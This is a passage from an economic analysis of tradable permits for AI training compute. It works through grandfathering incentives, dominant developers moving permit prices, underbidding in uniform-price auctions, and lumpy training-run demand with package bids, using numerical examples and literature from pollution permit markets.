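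Costello and Grainger prove that the same thing happens with any number of companies, as long as each extra unit of use is less profitable than the last. In their model, before the cap, a company chooses the level of use at which its marginal profit equals −δωθ. Here θ is the value of the free permits that one more unit of use would earn, ω is the chance that the government introduces the market, and δ is the weight the company gives to future income. If θ is positive, the company uses more than it would if it expected no regulation. An auction sets θ to zero, which removes the incentive for this extra use.

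They simulate the possible effect on 4,898 vessels fishing on the high seas, using estimates of each vessel's catch from satellite tracking. With no regulation, the simulated fish stock is 32 million tonnes and the yearly catch is 4.8 million. If owners expected each tonne they caught to earn them $500 in future fishing rights, the stock would eventually fall to 17.6 million tonnes and the catch to 3.4 million. The model is simplified and assumes every owner is certain that the market is coming, so the results show how the problem could grow but not how large it has been in practice.

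The damage would last for AI too, since a model trained during a rush would still exist after the cap began. Expecting free permits could lead developers to train some more capable models sooner, which would work against the cap if the government meant it to delay them.

The obvious remedy is to choose a baseline period that has already ended. Nash, in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, recommends a period before the government announces that it will give out permits in this way. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 but, by Costello and Grainger's account, based the first permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004. They suggest this may have led companies to emit more in those years, but do not estimate the effect.

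A past baseline works less well once companies know how governments usually allocate permits. People have publicly proposed compute caps since at least January 2026, so a developer could already be training with a future baseline in mind. An earlier baseline would avoid this, but it would require reliable records and would reward companies for their past size in an industry that changes quickly. Developers founded after the baseline period would receive nothing. Nash suggests that when companies anticipate grandfathering, the government should vary the allocation criteria at random within limits, so that companies can't predict what behaviour will earn permits.

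Costello and Grainger propose reversing the incentive by giving companies fewer permits the more compute they used before the cap. In the three-developer example, the government could offer each company 80 permits, minus one for each unit it trained in the year before the cap. If A, B and C trained 60, 40 and 20 units that year, as they would under the cap, the cap would in effect begin a year early. They would receive 20, 40 and 60 permits, which add up to 120.

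But the largest users gain least from the offer. If A limits itself to 60 units in the first year, its training is worth $4.2 billion and its 20 free permits are worth $800 million, for a total of $5 billion. If it ignores the offer, it can use 100 units for training worth $5 billion and buy all its permits later. A is therefore indifferent, and a slightly larger developer would refuse. A company that had trained nothing could claim 80 permits worth $3.2 billion, so the government would also need a way to exclude companies that existed only to collect permits.

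## Large traders who move the permit price

Developer A uses half of all the permits in the three-developer example, but the calculations so far have treated it as a price taker. A developer that large would notice that its purchases raise the permit price and its sales lower it.

### One dominant developer

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a permit market with one large trader and many price takers. As Montero (2009) describes the model in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, the large trader first announces how many permits it will buy or sell, and the price then moves until the small traders are willing to take the other side.

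Suppose A is the large trader, and measure prices in millions of dollars. At a price of p, B and C together want 140 − 2p permits. If A ends up with q permits, B and C have 120 − q between them, so the price must be

p = 10 + q/2.

Each extra permit that A keeps therefore raises the price by $0.5 million. If A starts with s permits, it buys q − s of them, or sells some if this number is negative. One more permit costs A the market price, plus an extra $0.5 million on every permit it is buying. A stops when its marginal value has fallen to this combined cost:

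100 − q = (10 + q/2) + (q − s)/2, which gives q = 45 + s/4.

A price taker would ignore the term (q − s)/2 and end up with 60 permits, however many it started with. The table shows how the result changes when A accounts for this term.

| A's initial permits | A's final permits | Price ($ million) | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 32.5 | 169 |
| 40 | 55 | 37.5 | 19 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
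| 90 | 67.5 | 43.75 | 42 |
| 120 | 75 | 47.5 | 169 |

When A starts with no permits, it buys 15 fewer than is efficient in order to keep the price down. Its profit is $2,025 million, compared with $1,800 million if it had bought 60 permits at $40 million each. B and C lose $394 million, of which $225 million goes to A and $169 million is wasted. When A starts with all 120 permits, it sells 15 fewer than is efficient in order to keep the price up, and the waste is the same. Only an initial allocation of 60 permits to A leads to the efficient outcome, because A then has no reason to trade and gains nothing by moving the price.

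The largest of these losses is only about 2% of the $7,600 million that the permits could be worth. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the dominant trader's initial allocation and its efficient use, so it depends heavily on which developer receives the surplus. If the government instead gave all 120 permits to C, and A and B were price takers, C would keep 45 permits rather than 20, the price would be $52.5 million and the loss would be $469 million.

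Hahn and Stavins cite Malik (2002), who showed that a dominant seller may keep more permits than it needs and leave the excess unused. Malik also found that a dominant seller has less power if some buyers are willing to exceed their permits and pay the penalty, because these buyers stop buying when the price gets too high. A low penalty for missing permits would therefore restrain a dominant AI developer, but only by letting its rivals break the cap.

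### Why the regulator can't simply give A its 60 permits

A's efficient use depends on B's and C's values as well as its own. A regulator that knew all three companies' values could assign 60, 40 and 20 permits directly and would not need a market. The right number also changes, as when developer D entered the market in the earlier example and A's efficient use fell to 50. Montero adds that politics would stop a regulator from constantly adjusting companies' allocations, even if it had the information.

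The regulator doesn't need to be exact, however. If it gave A 50 permits instead of 60, the loss would be less than $5 million. The greater difficulty is finding even a rough figure, because A would exaggerate its plans to get more free permits.

### Several large traders

Westskog (1996) extended Hahn's model to several large traders, each of which chooses how much to trade while taking the others' choices as given. Suppose A and C are both large, B is a price taker, and each starts with 40 permits. A holds back purchases to lower the price and C holds back sales to raise it, so A buys only 10 permits from C instead of 20. They lose $100 million of the possible $400 million gain. The two effects on the price cancel out, so it is still $40 million, the same as in an efficient market, and a regulator could not detect the problem from the price alone.

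Montero points out that this approach works badly when there are few small traders. In the model, large traders can trade only at a market price that the small traders set. If the small traders are a tiny part of the market, even a modest order moves the price a lot, so the model predicts almost no trade. In reality, two large companies with a lot to gain from a trade would negotiate directly.

*Bilateral Oligopoly, Private Information, and Pollution Permit Markets* (Malueg and Yates, 2009) models a market without small traders. In Montero's account of the model, each company gives a market maker a schedule of how many permits it would buy or sell at each price. A company can move its stated schedule up or down, but can't change how steeply it responds to the price. The market maker then finds the price at which purchases match sales. Buyers understate how much they want, and sellers overstate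 how much their permits are worth to them.

If A, B and C each start with 40 permits and behave this way, A ends with about 53, B with 40 and C with about 27. They make two-thirds of the efficient trade and lose one-ninth of the possible gain. More generally, n developers whose marginal values fall at the same rate make (n − 1)/n of the efficient trade and lose 1/n² of the possible gain. Five developers would lose 4%, and ten would lose 1%.

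These low figures depend on the restriction that companies can't change the steepness of their schedules. Montero sees no good reason for this restriction other than convenience. Without it, he expects the model to have many possible outcomes, including the efficient one, and the theory wouldn't indicate which to expect. The predictions for a market of five developers are therefore much less reliable than those for one dominant developer among price takers.

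### Underbidding in auctions

When permits are resold, large sellers' influence on the price can offset that of large buyers. If the government auctions all the permits, every developer is a buyer and wants a lower price.

Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, studied this problem in uniform-price auctions, in which every winner pays the same price per unit. A bidder that wants several units knows that its bid for the last one may set the price of all the others, so it bids less than that unit is worth. Ausubel and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, uniform-price auctions have no efficient equilibrium when bidders want several units. (An equilibrium is a set of bids that no bidder would gain by changing.)

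In a small example, the government sells two permits at a price equal to the highest losing bid. One developer values each permit at $60 million, and another values each at $50 million. If both bid their true values, the first wins both permits at $50 million each and gains $20 million. If each instead bids its true value for one permit and nothing for the second, each gets one permit free, and the first developer gains $60 million. It could win both by bidding more for the second permit, but the price would rise to $50 million each and its gain would fall to $20 million. When both hold back their bids, one permit goes to the developer that values it less, and the government raises no revenue.

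Applying Malueg and Yates's approach to an auction of all 120 permits gives a less extreme result. A bids as if its first permit were worth about $73 million instead of $100 million, B as if its first were worth $60 million instead of $80 million, and C about $47 million instead of $60 million. The price falls from $40 million to $20 million. The permits still go mostly to the right developers, with about 53 for A, 40 for B and 27 for C, the same as when they traded from equal shares.

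The table shows how this changes as the number of developers grows, with 40 permits per developer and their average values unchanged. The middle column gives the loss as a fraction of what the developers could gain by trading, starting from equal shares.

| Developers bidding | Gain from trade lost | Auction price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 20 |
| 5 | 4% | 30 |
| 10 | 1% | 35.6 |
| Very many | 0% | 40 |

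Underbidding therefore costs the government far more than it costs the developers. With three bidders, the misallocation wastes $44 million, but auction revenue falls by $2.4 billion. Under the earlier assumptions about taxes, losing the tax cuts that this revenue could have funded would cost the economy about $450 million, roughly ten times as much as the misallocation. A government that wants an auction mainly for the revenue therefore has more reason to worry about large bidders than one that only wants the permits to go to the developers who value them most.

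Experiments confirm that bidders do this. Ausubel and colleagues cite Kagel and Levin (2001), who found substantial underbidding in uniform-price auctions, whether bidders submitted one set of bids or bid over several rounds. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and colleagues (2006) sold sports cards to collectors and found that underbidding weakened with more competition but did not disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders or units can significantly reduce underbidding.

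This weakens the case for the sealed-bid auction with a single price, which did well against collusion in the experiments by Burtraw and colleagues. The usual alternative is a pay-as-bid auction, in which each winner pays its own bids. Ausubel and colleagues found that neither auction is always more efficient or always raises more revenue. Pay-as-bid auctions do better on both measures when bidders are similar and each values all its units equally, up to some maximum. But A, B and C differ in size, and each extra permit is worth less to them than the last. Pay-as-bid auctions were also slower to reveal changes in permit values in laboratory experiments, so a government would have to weigh any extra revenue against a less reliable price.

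A large developer might also skip the auction and buy permits from the winners afterwards, as Montero describes a dominant company doing. If A did this, it would buy 45 permits from B and C at $32.5 million each, as it did when it started with none. B and C would expect this and bid up to $32.5 million in the auction, more than the extra permits would be worth for their own use. The government would receive $3.9 billion instead of $4.8 billion.

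### Paying large bidders not to underbid

Montero's 2008 solution keeps the uniform price but gives each bidder a rebate. After the rebate, a bidder pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes permits they could have used. This amount depends on the others' bids, not its own, so a bidder cannot gain by misstating what permits are worth to it.

If A weren't in the auction, B and C would share all 120 permits and would each value another at $10 million. As A takes permits from them, the value they give up rises to $40 million for the sixtieth permit. The average is $25 million, so A pays $1.5 billion for its 60 permits instead of $2.4 billion. By the same calculation, B pays $1.2 billion and C pays $700 million. The government collects $3.4 billion, which is less than the $4.8 billion it would get if everyone bid truthfully without rebates, but more than the $2.4 billion it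 gets when all three underbid.

The rebates are largest for the bidders with the most influence on the price. Montero calculated them for a hypothetical auction among five plants that discharge waste into Chile's Bío Bío River. One plant would receive about $578,000 a year, and the smallest would receive $38. Cutting pollution and paying for permits would cost the plants a total of $6.2 million a year, compared with $11.7 million if the government set the same concentration limit for every plant's waste.

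Montero's procedure would be hard to defend in public for AI because the biggest developer would get the biggest discount. A would pay an average of $25 million a permit, B $30 million and C $35 million. The procedure also had mixed results in the experiment reported by Requate. If bidders form a cartel, the outcome is still efficient in theory, but the government may collect very little.

### Can a large buyer keep holding back?

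Hahn's model assumes that A trades only once. Suppose instead that A starts with no permits and can buy in several rounds before the end of the year. After the first round it has 45 permits and values another at $55 million, while B and C value theirs at $32.5 million, so A gains by buying more. Setting s = 45 in the formula shows that A buys until it has about 56 permits, which raises the price to $38.1 million. After a third round it has 59. B and C can predict that the price will rise, so they won't sell at $32.5 million in the first round.

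Coase described this kind of problem in 1972 for a monopoly seller of a durable good. Customers expect the seller to cut its price after selling to the keenest buyers, so they wait. Within a single year, a dominant seller of permits would have the same problem as a dominant buyer.

Liski and Montero (2009), in *Market power in an exhaustible resource market*, show that banking leaves a large buyer with much less power over the price than a large seller. They studied a market in which the cap tightens over time, so companies save permits for later. Small companies with spare permits can bank them until the large buyer returns, but those short of permits can't wait in the same way, because they have to cover their use every year. A large seller can therefore keep the price high by selling slowly, while a large buyer struggles to convince anyone that it will keep buying too little.

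Liski and Montero's numerical example has one large company and a group of small ones, with identical total costs and yearly permits. An extra stock of permits is divided between the two sides at the start. If the large company receives the whole stock, the opening price is 55% above the efficient level and total costs are 28% too high. If it receives none, the opening price is only about 4% too low and total costs are 7% too high. When the large company could trade only once, at the start, it did similar damage as a buyer and as a seller, so the difference comes from being able to trade repeatedly.

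In Hahn's model, taking permits away from A helps only until A is down to 60, and taking more does harm. But Liski and Montero conclude that if companies can bank permits, moving permits from a large company to small ones always makes manipulation less likely. They see this as an argument for auctions, which make every large company a buyer. If a large company tried to keep an auction price down, small bidders would buy extra permits to sell to it later.

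Large buyers are in an even weaker position when there are several of them, because each would benefit if the others bought less while it bought more. Liski and Montero suggest that large buyers who trade in the same market year after year might still keep prices low by colluding, under the threat that they will abandon their agreement if anyone breaks it. In his survey, Montero is more doubtful that such threats would work while small companies hold the stock of permits.

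The argument would suit a compute cap in one respect. Companies save permits if they expect them to become scarcer, either because the government tightens the cap or because demand grows under a fixed one, and demand for AI compute has been growing quickly. But the argument depends on small holders who can save permits and sell them later. If only a few large developers are allowed to buy at auction, nobody else will have permits to sell them. Liski and Montero also assume that everyone can see how many permits each company has and that future conditions are certain.

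### Laboratory markets and double auctions

People in experiments seem to manipulate prices, though less than the theory predicts. *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets* (Schnier, Doyle and colleagues, 2014) tested the kind of market that Malueg and Yates described. Participants recognised that they could gain by misstating what they wanted, but did so less than predicted. AI developers might come closer to the theory because they could hire specialists to calculate their bids.

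The form of the market may also matter. On many exchanges, companies trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place whenever two match, so prices can differ from one trade to the next. Suppose B holds 70 permits and C holds 50, and each values its last one at $10 million. If A can buy permits one at a time for just over what they are worth to the seller, it pays about $10 million for the first and $40 million for the sixtieth. Buying another permit no longer raises the cost of the earlier ones, so A has no reason to stop before 60. The outcome is efficient, although B and C receive only $1.5 billion for permits that would have sold for $2.4 billion at a single market price.

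B and C might refuse the early offers, knowing that A will pay more later. A would then have to pay more but would still want to keep buying until it had about 60. In theory, a double auction with many small trades should therefore waste less than Hahn's single announcement.

An active resale market doesn't always correct an inefficient first allocation. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, high emitters kept too many of the permits they received for free. A dominant AI developer would be in the same position under grandfathering, since it would start with more permits than it could use efficiently.

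### Evidence from real permit markets

Liski and Montero report that four companies in the American sulphur dioxide market, American Electric Power, Southern Company, FirstEnergy and Allegheny Power, together received about 43% of the permits issued for 1995–1999. All four built up a surplus in those years, which could have made them powerful sellers. But from 2000 they used more permits than they received, and Liski and Montero projected that each would need to buy permits over 1995–2012 as a whole.

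Under their theory, this leaves little room for manipulation. The companies' trades also suggest there was little. By the end of 2000, American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million permits and Southern Company about 1.5 million, which a large buyer trying to keep the price down would not do. Montero also cites his work with Ellerman (2007), which found that total emissions from 1995 to 2003 were close to what they would expect in a competitive market.

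None of this directly tests whether large companies moved the price. A direct test would compare the permit price with each company's marginal cost of cutting emissions, and neither study had reliable estimates of those costs. The first argument also relies on the theory that large buyers have little power, so it can't be evidence for that theory.

RECLAIM, the nitrogen oxide market around Los Angeles, gives more reason for concern. Power plants received nearly 25% of its permits. Montero discusses a study by Kolstad and Wolak (2008), who found that electricity generators used permits bought at above-average prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify charging more for their electricity. They could do this because permit prices varied widely from one deal to another. Montero suggests another explanation, that the generators bargained badly because they were in a hurry to produce electricity while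 its price was high, but he notes that this doesn't fit all of Kolstad and Wolak's findings.

Even a company that is small in the permit market can carry out this kind of manipulation, but it requires privately negotiated prices and a regulator that might later ask companies to justify what they charge. AI developers don't face such price regulation, but they might still point to an expensive permit when a large customer complains about a price rise.

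*Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets* (Yates, Doyle and colleagues, 2013) reports a more reassuring result. It applies a model to water pollution in North Carolina's Neuse River and finds that the market's performance is not very sensitive to its structure. That fits the small losses in the three-developer example, although it also comes from a model rather than actual trades.

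### Five to ten AI developers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international regulation of the most advanced AI could focus on 5–10 of the world's biggest companies. He expected that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs (the largest yet attempted), and only once or twice a year each. Such a run takes months and occupies a large fraction of the company's computing power. These figures date from September 2024, so they are only a rough guide to the current number of large buyers.

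Five to ten developers, each making one or two training runs a year, would make 5 to 20 runs in total. If each run used 10^27 FLOP, or 100 permits, they would want 500 to 2,000 permits. Under a cap of 1,000, a single run would use a tenth of the permits, so one developer's decision to make a second run could change the price for everyone.

An auction could have fewer independent bidders than developers. Belfield notes that some developers depend on "compute partnerships" with the largest technology companies, which own the data centres. If ten developers bid as five pairs because they shared an owner or a cloud provider, the auction price in the earlier table would fall from $35.6 million to $30 million. The US market for permits to produce and use ozone-depleting chemicals was even more concentrated. Hahn and Stavins report that two companies accounted for 75% of American production, and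 that the ban on trading permits across borders shielded them from foreign competition.

How often developers train also affects whether Liski and Montero's argument applies to them. A power station needs permits all year, so everyone expects it to return to the market. A developer with one large run planned for September may buy nearly all its permits in a few weeks. That is closer to the version of Liski and Montero's model in which the large company trades only once, and a large buyer does about as much damage as a large seller.

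If the government is the only seller, it can hold out for a better price, as small holders otherwise would. In the three-developer auction, it could set a minimum price of $35 million per permit. At that price, A, B and C would together want 135 permits, more than the 120 on sale. None of them could lower the price further by bidding for fewer, so they would have no reason to leave any unsold. The government would collect at least $4.2 billion, compared with $2.4 billion if developers underbid and there were no minimum. But if it overestimated the permits' value and set the minimum at $45 million, developers would buy at most 105, and the cap would in effect be tighter than the government intended.

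Letting outsiders buy permits at auction would also bring in holders who could wait to sell. But speculators can cause inefficiencies of their own when they misjudge what a developer will pay.

Governments could be the large traders if countries could sell parts of their national caps to each other. Montero explains that a country can influence a world permit price even if its companies are all small. A tax on permits sold abroad reduces the supply and raises the price, while a subsidy for cleaner technology reduces the country's demand and lowers the price. A subsidy for training methods that use fewer FLOP would likewise lower the price of compute permits, and other countries would find it hard to object.

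The shares a treaty gives countries therefore matter in the same way as A's initial allocation. Liski and Montero examined a hypothetical carbon market lasting until 2050 in which the former Soviet Union kept the 24% share of permits it had under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They calculated that it would gain by holding permits back, and that the risk of this would be much smaller if its share were closer to 18%. Negotiators dividing a world compute cap between the United States and China would need similar estimates of each country's future use, and both governments would have reason to exaggerate their own.

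## Training runs that need permits in large blocks

The developers in the earlier examples could mostly use any number of permits, with each one worth a little less than the last. A developer planning one big training run may need 60 permits and have no use for 59. Economists call this lumpy demand. When demand is lumpy, there can be no price at which developers want exactly the number of permits on sale, even if trading is free, everyone's values are public and nobody tries to influence the price.

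### Three runs and 100 permits

Suppose a government issues 100 permits, and three developers each plan one training run. After the cost of chips and electricity, run X is worth $90 million, run Y $70 million and run Z $65 million. Run X needs 60 permits, and the other two need 50 each. Part of the block a run needs is worth nothing to its developer, and so are extra permits.

X and Y together would need 110 permits, so X can't share the cap with either of the others. The choice is between X alone, worth $90 million, and Y and Z together, worth $135 million. Y and Z are the better choice, but X can pay the most per permit, up to $1.5 million, compared with $1.4 million for Y and $1.3 million for Z. The table shows what happens at each price.

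| Price per permit ($ million) | Who wants to buy | Permits wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Nobody | 0 | 100 unsold |
| 1.4 to 1.5 | X | 60 | 40 unsold |
| 1.3 to 1.4 | X and Y | 110 | 10 too few |
| Below 1.3 | X, Y and Z | 160 | 60 too few |

At exactly $1.4 million, Y is equally willing to buy 50 permits or none, but no number in between, so total demand is either 60 or 110. Demand jumps in the same way at the other two boundaries, so no price produces a demand of 100.

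If the price is $1.45 million per permit, X runs and 40 permits go unused, which loses a third of the possible value. A price of $1.35 million could be worse, because X and Y would together ask for 110 permits. If the government scales both requests down in proportion, X gets about 55 and Y about 45, and neither can run. If it serves Y in full, the remaining 50 permits would be enough for Z, but Z won't pay that price.

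The problem arises because the blocks differ in size. If X also needed only 50 permits, its run and Y's would fill the cap exactly, and any price between $1.3 million and $1.4 million would work. Large blocks do no harm when they are all the same size and the cap is a multiple of that size.

In *Linear Pricing Mechanisms for Markets without Convexity*, Milgrom and Watt (2022) point out that the usual proofs that a market-clearing price exists assume there are no start-up or other fixed costs, which are common in electricity and fishing.

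### When two developers can't make the deal alone

Without a market price, the developers could still negotiate. Suppose the government gives X 34 permits and Y and Z 33 each, so nobody can run anything yet. X can sell 17 permits each to Y and Z. They would then have 50 each, and the total value would rise from zero to $135 million.

They then must divide the $135 million. X and Y could leave Z out, since their 67 permits are enough for X's run, so they will want at least $90 million between them. The same is true of X and Z. Y and Z have 66 permits, enough for Y's run, so they will want at least $70 million. A division that satisfies all three pairs gives X between $45 million and $65 million, and Y and Z between $25 million and $45 million each. For example, X might charge Y $30 million and Z $25 million, which leaves Y and Z with $40 million each.

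That still leaves a lot to bargain over, and the order of the deals can make bargaining harder. Once X has sold 17 permits to Y, its other 17 are useless to anyone but Z. X could ask nearly $65 million for them, while Z could offer almost nothing. Each may also misstate what the permits are worth to it, as in any private negotiation.

Z is especially vulnerable if it has already spent money on the run. Suppose it has paid a non-refundable $25 million for data centre time, which is already deducted from the $65 million. Once that money is spent, completing the run is worth $90 million to Z. If X demands $80 million for the last 17 permits, Z should pay, because it then loses $15 million overall instead of $25 million. Economists call this hold-up. A developer that expects it may not reserve the data centre at all.

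Under other initial allocations, no two developers can make a deal that benefits both, even if they bargain honestly. Suppose X gets 60 permits, Y gets 40 and Z gets none. Y needs only 10 more permits for a run worth $70 million, but selling them would force X to give up a run worth $90 million. Z would pay up to $65 million for 50 of X's permits, which is also too little. X would gain only by selling to Y and Z in a single deal, for more than $90 million in total.

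If the developers only trade in pairs, X does its training run and the economy loses $45 million. If the government had given Y and Z 50 permits each, the developers would have reached the best outcome without trading. The initial allocation can therefore affect efficiency even when trading is free.

### Holding part of a block

A developer that buys its permits gradually may end up with too few. Suppose the government sells the 100 permits in small batches. X has bought 35 and Y has bought 25, at $1.2 million each, and 40 are left. Each developer needs 25 more, so only one can finish its block.

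Both have already spent their money, so they now compare the price of the last 25 permits with the full value of their runs. Y will pay up to $2.8 million per permit and X up to $3.6 million. If X wins at $2.8 million per permit, its whole block costs $112 million for a run worth $90 million. X loses $22 million, but it would have lost $42 million by stopping. Y has spent $30 million on permits it can't use.

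Resale doesn't help Y here. Y holds 25 permits and the government has 15 left, but Z needs 50. None of the 40 permits can be used that year, but Y might be able to save its 25 for a later run if the rules allow banking.

Economists call this risk the exposure problem. Developers that foresee it will bid cautiously in early rounds or stay out, even if their runs are the best use of the permits.

### Package bids

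A package bid removes the risk of paying for only part of a block. Y can bid up to $70 million for 50 permits and pay nothing unless it gets all of them. The government chooses the combination of bids with the highest total. If all three developers bid their full values, Y and Z win because their bids total $135 million, which is more than X's $90 million.

But if winners pay what they bid, Y and Z have a reason to bid less. Their bids only need to total more than X's $90 million, and each would prefer the other to pay most of that. If both bid $44 million, their total is $88 million and X wins. To avoid this, they would have to agree on how to split the total without knowing each other's values, and the auction's rules might forbid them to talk. A large bidder doesn't have this problem, so package bids can favour it over small bidders who would together make better use of the permits.

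The government could instead apply the principle behind Montero's rebates and charge each winner only what the other bidders lose because it took part. Without Y in the auction, X would win with $90 million. With Y, the other bidders get only the $65 million from Z's run, so Y pays the $25 million difference. Z pays $20 million by the same calculation. This removes the reason to underbid, but the government receives a total of $45 million for permits that X offered to buy for $90 million.

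This rule also rewards collusion. If Y and Z each bid $90 million, either bid alone matches X's, so neither Y nor Z appears to make the other bidders worse off, and both get their permits free. The government could require the winners to pay at least $90 million together, perhaps $47.5 million from Y and $42.5 million from Z. That protects its revenue but again gives them some reason to underbid.

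Finding the best combination of bids can also be difficult. Forty package bids have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Milgrom and Watt (2025), in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups*, note that exactly efficient allocations can be hard to calculate in markets like these, while approximately efficient ones are generally easier.

Choosing the winning bids would be simple for training compute permits because the permits are all alike. A computer can go through the bids one at a time and record the highest total value it can get from each number of permits. With 40 bids and 1,000 permits, that takes about 40,000 steps, which is trivial. The calculation becomes much harder if bids combine different things, such as several kinds of chip in different places at different hours.

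Milgrom and Watt propose a simpler alternative, in which buyers pay a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. In *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, they prove that such prices exist despite lumpy demand or supply, and that the market never runs a deficit. They also show that the value lost in any allocation can't exceed the market's budget deficit plus what traders lose by not getting the quantities they want at the chosen price.

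In the example, suppose the price is $1.4 million per permit and only X buys. All three developers get what they want, since Y is indifferent at that price, but the government has 40 unsold permits, priced at $56 million in total. The loss therefore can't be more than $56 million, and it is actually $45 million. A regulator could calculate this limit from the price and the number of unsold permits, as long as every developer got what it wanted.

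The available figures on package auctions mostly measure how much people use them, not how well they work. The founders of OneChronos, which runs a share-trading venue based on package bids, wrote in *Launch HN* (2022) that about $1 trillion a year passed through such auctions in various industries. OneChronos reports that an average of $12.66 billion in American shares traded on its venue each day in January 2026. This is good evidence that computers can handle package bids quickly at large scale. It doesn't show how much value package bids add, or whether small bidders can combine successfully against a large one. Shares also come in small units and have many buyers, so they are a poor test of a market with a few large blocks.

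### Why more developers would help

If each permit produced a proportional share of a run's value, the example would have a clearing price of $1.4 million per permit. X would use 60 permits and Y the other 40, for a total value of $146 million. With whole blocks, the best possible total is $135 million. The table shows how this gap changes as the number of developers of each kind and the cap grow in proportion.

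| Developers of each kind | Cap | Best total with divisible blocks ($ million) | Best total with whole blocks ($ million) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 146 | 135 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 438 | 410 | 6.4% |
| 6 | 600 | 876 | 870 | 0.7% |
| 101 | 10,100 | 14,746 | 14,740 | 0.04% |

With six of each, the best plan is five X runs and six Y runs, which use all 600 permits. More developers mean more ways to fit the blocks together.

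The general result comes from a theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman, which Ross Starr used in 1969 to study large markets with lumpy demand. The theorem is about adding together many sets of choices with gaps. In a market for a single kind of permit, it implies that if blocks could be divided, the best plan would need to split at most one developer's block. The value lost by using whole blocks is therefore less than the value of one run, however many developers there are. One run is a large share of the total value with three developers but a negligible share with 300.

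A market with five to ten developers would be near the top of the table. Under a cap of 1,000 permits, ten runs that each needed 100 permits would use them all. If each run needed 150, there would be enough for six runs, with 100 permits left over.

### Choosing between two training methods

Lumpy choices can also alter the earlier conclusion about trading costs. A small change in the initial allocation made little difference to the final one when each permit cost the same amount to trade. Hahn and Stavins report Montero's 1998 finding that this may not hold when companies choose between distinct technologies, because the value of another permit then jumps instead of falling gradually.

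Suppose permits sell for $40 million and a buyer also pays $10 million in trading costs for each one. A developer needs 60 permits for its planned run, but a new training method that costs $900 million would cut this to 40. If the developer starts with 49 permits, it can keep the old method and buy 11 more for $550 million, or adopt the new method and sell 9 for $360 million, at a net cost of $540 million. The new method is $10 million cheaper, so the developer adopts it and uses 40 permits.

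If the developer starts with 51 permits instead, buying 9 more costs $450 million, while adopting the new method and selling 11 costs a net $460 million, so it keeps the old method and uses 60 permits. The two extra free permits raise its use by 20 and turn it from a seller into a buyer. Without trading costs, the new method would save $800 million worth of permits but cost $900 million, so the developer would reject it however many permits it started with.

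### How lumpy is AI training?

A developer chooses the size of its run, so it doesn't need exactly 60 permits. In scaling laws, the formulas researchers fit to the results of many training runs, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases. Bornstein and Bedi's model of inference has the same shape, with an error of x^(−k). If that formula applied to training and k were 0.05, cutting a run from 60 permits to 50 would raise the model's error by less than 1%.

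A little flexibility in the size of a run can be enough to produce a clearing price. Suppose X could also do a run worth $82 million with 50 permits. The last 10 permits of its original plan would then be worth only $0.8 million each. At any price between $1.3 million and $1.4 million, X and Y would each buy 50, for a total value of $152 million. This would replace the previous best plan, in which Y and Z produced $135 million.

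However, scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, not the developer's profit. A slightly better model may be worth far more than a slightly worse one if it wins customers from a competitor. A training run also has fixed costs, such as the staff needed to prepare and supervise it.

Developer A from the earlier examples values each further permit at $100 million minus $1 million for every permit it already uses. Suppose A must also pay a fixed cost of $1,250 million if it trains at all. At a price of $50 million, A would buy 50 permits and gain $1,250 million before the fixed cost, so it would just break even. If the price were slightly higher, A would buy none. Its demand would drop from 50 permits to zero, even though its models improve smoothly with compute.

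Estimates of the size of a frontier run vary widely. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, indicates that developers used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for frontier models in 2025. That implies 1 to 10 permits, compared with Bornstein and Bedi's figure of nearly 100. Under a cap of 1,000 permits, a run of 10 would use 1% of the total and cause little trouble.

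### Experiments can fill the gaps

What the cap covers may matter more than the size of the largest run. Calero Forero estimates that final runs use only about a tenth of research and development compute, and developers can often do the other work in smaller pieces.

Barnett catalogued 36 technical advances used in training two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. The experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of a permit. Nine of the advances needed negligible compute, and about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

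Compute use for the other advances was growing by about 2.5 times a year. Barnett calculated that if this continued, the typical one of these advances would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, still only a tenth of a permit. His figures understate the total because they exclude most failed experiments and later tests on larger models. But he expects that researchers would run smaller experiments, and stop unpromising ones sooner, if compute became scarce.

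Small experiments help because they can use the permits left over between large blocks. Suppose the government covers all research and development under a cap of 1,000 permits. X, Y and Z plan the same runs as before, and developers together want 2,300 − 1,000p permits for experiments when each permit costs p million dollars. At $1.41 million, they want 890 for experiments and X wants 60 for its run, leaving 50. Y could use those 50, but they would cost $70.5 million and its run is worth $70 million.

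There is still no price that clears the market exactly, but a $0.5 million discount for Y would be enough to clear it. In the original example, it would take $15 million in discounts to persuade Y and Z to run at a price high enough to deter X. A cap like Christoph's, which covers only large final runs, would exclude most of the work that could fill the gaps.

### Chips come in blocks too

Large runs also need many chips at once, but this affects permits mainly when the cap is on chips rather than FLOP. Barnett distinguishes the number of operations in an experiment from the speed of the hardware. One of the advances he lists, a method called ZeRO for dividing training among many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. That experiment would need a block of permits under a cap on chips, but almost none under a cap on FLOP.

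An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If developers achieve 40% of this, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 100 days on 290,000 H100s, or about eight years on 10,000. A small cluster therefore limits how large a run a developer can finish in a year, but the developer can still use one permit at a time.

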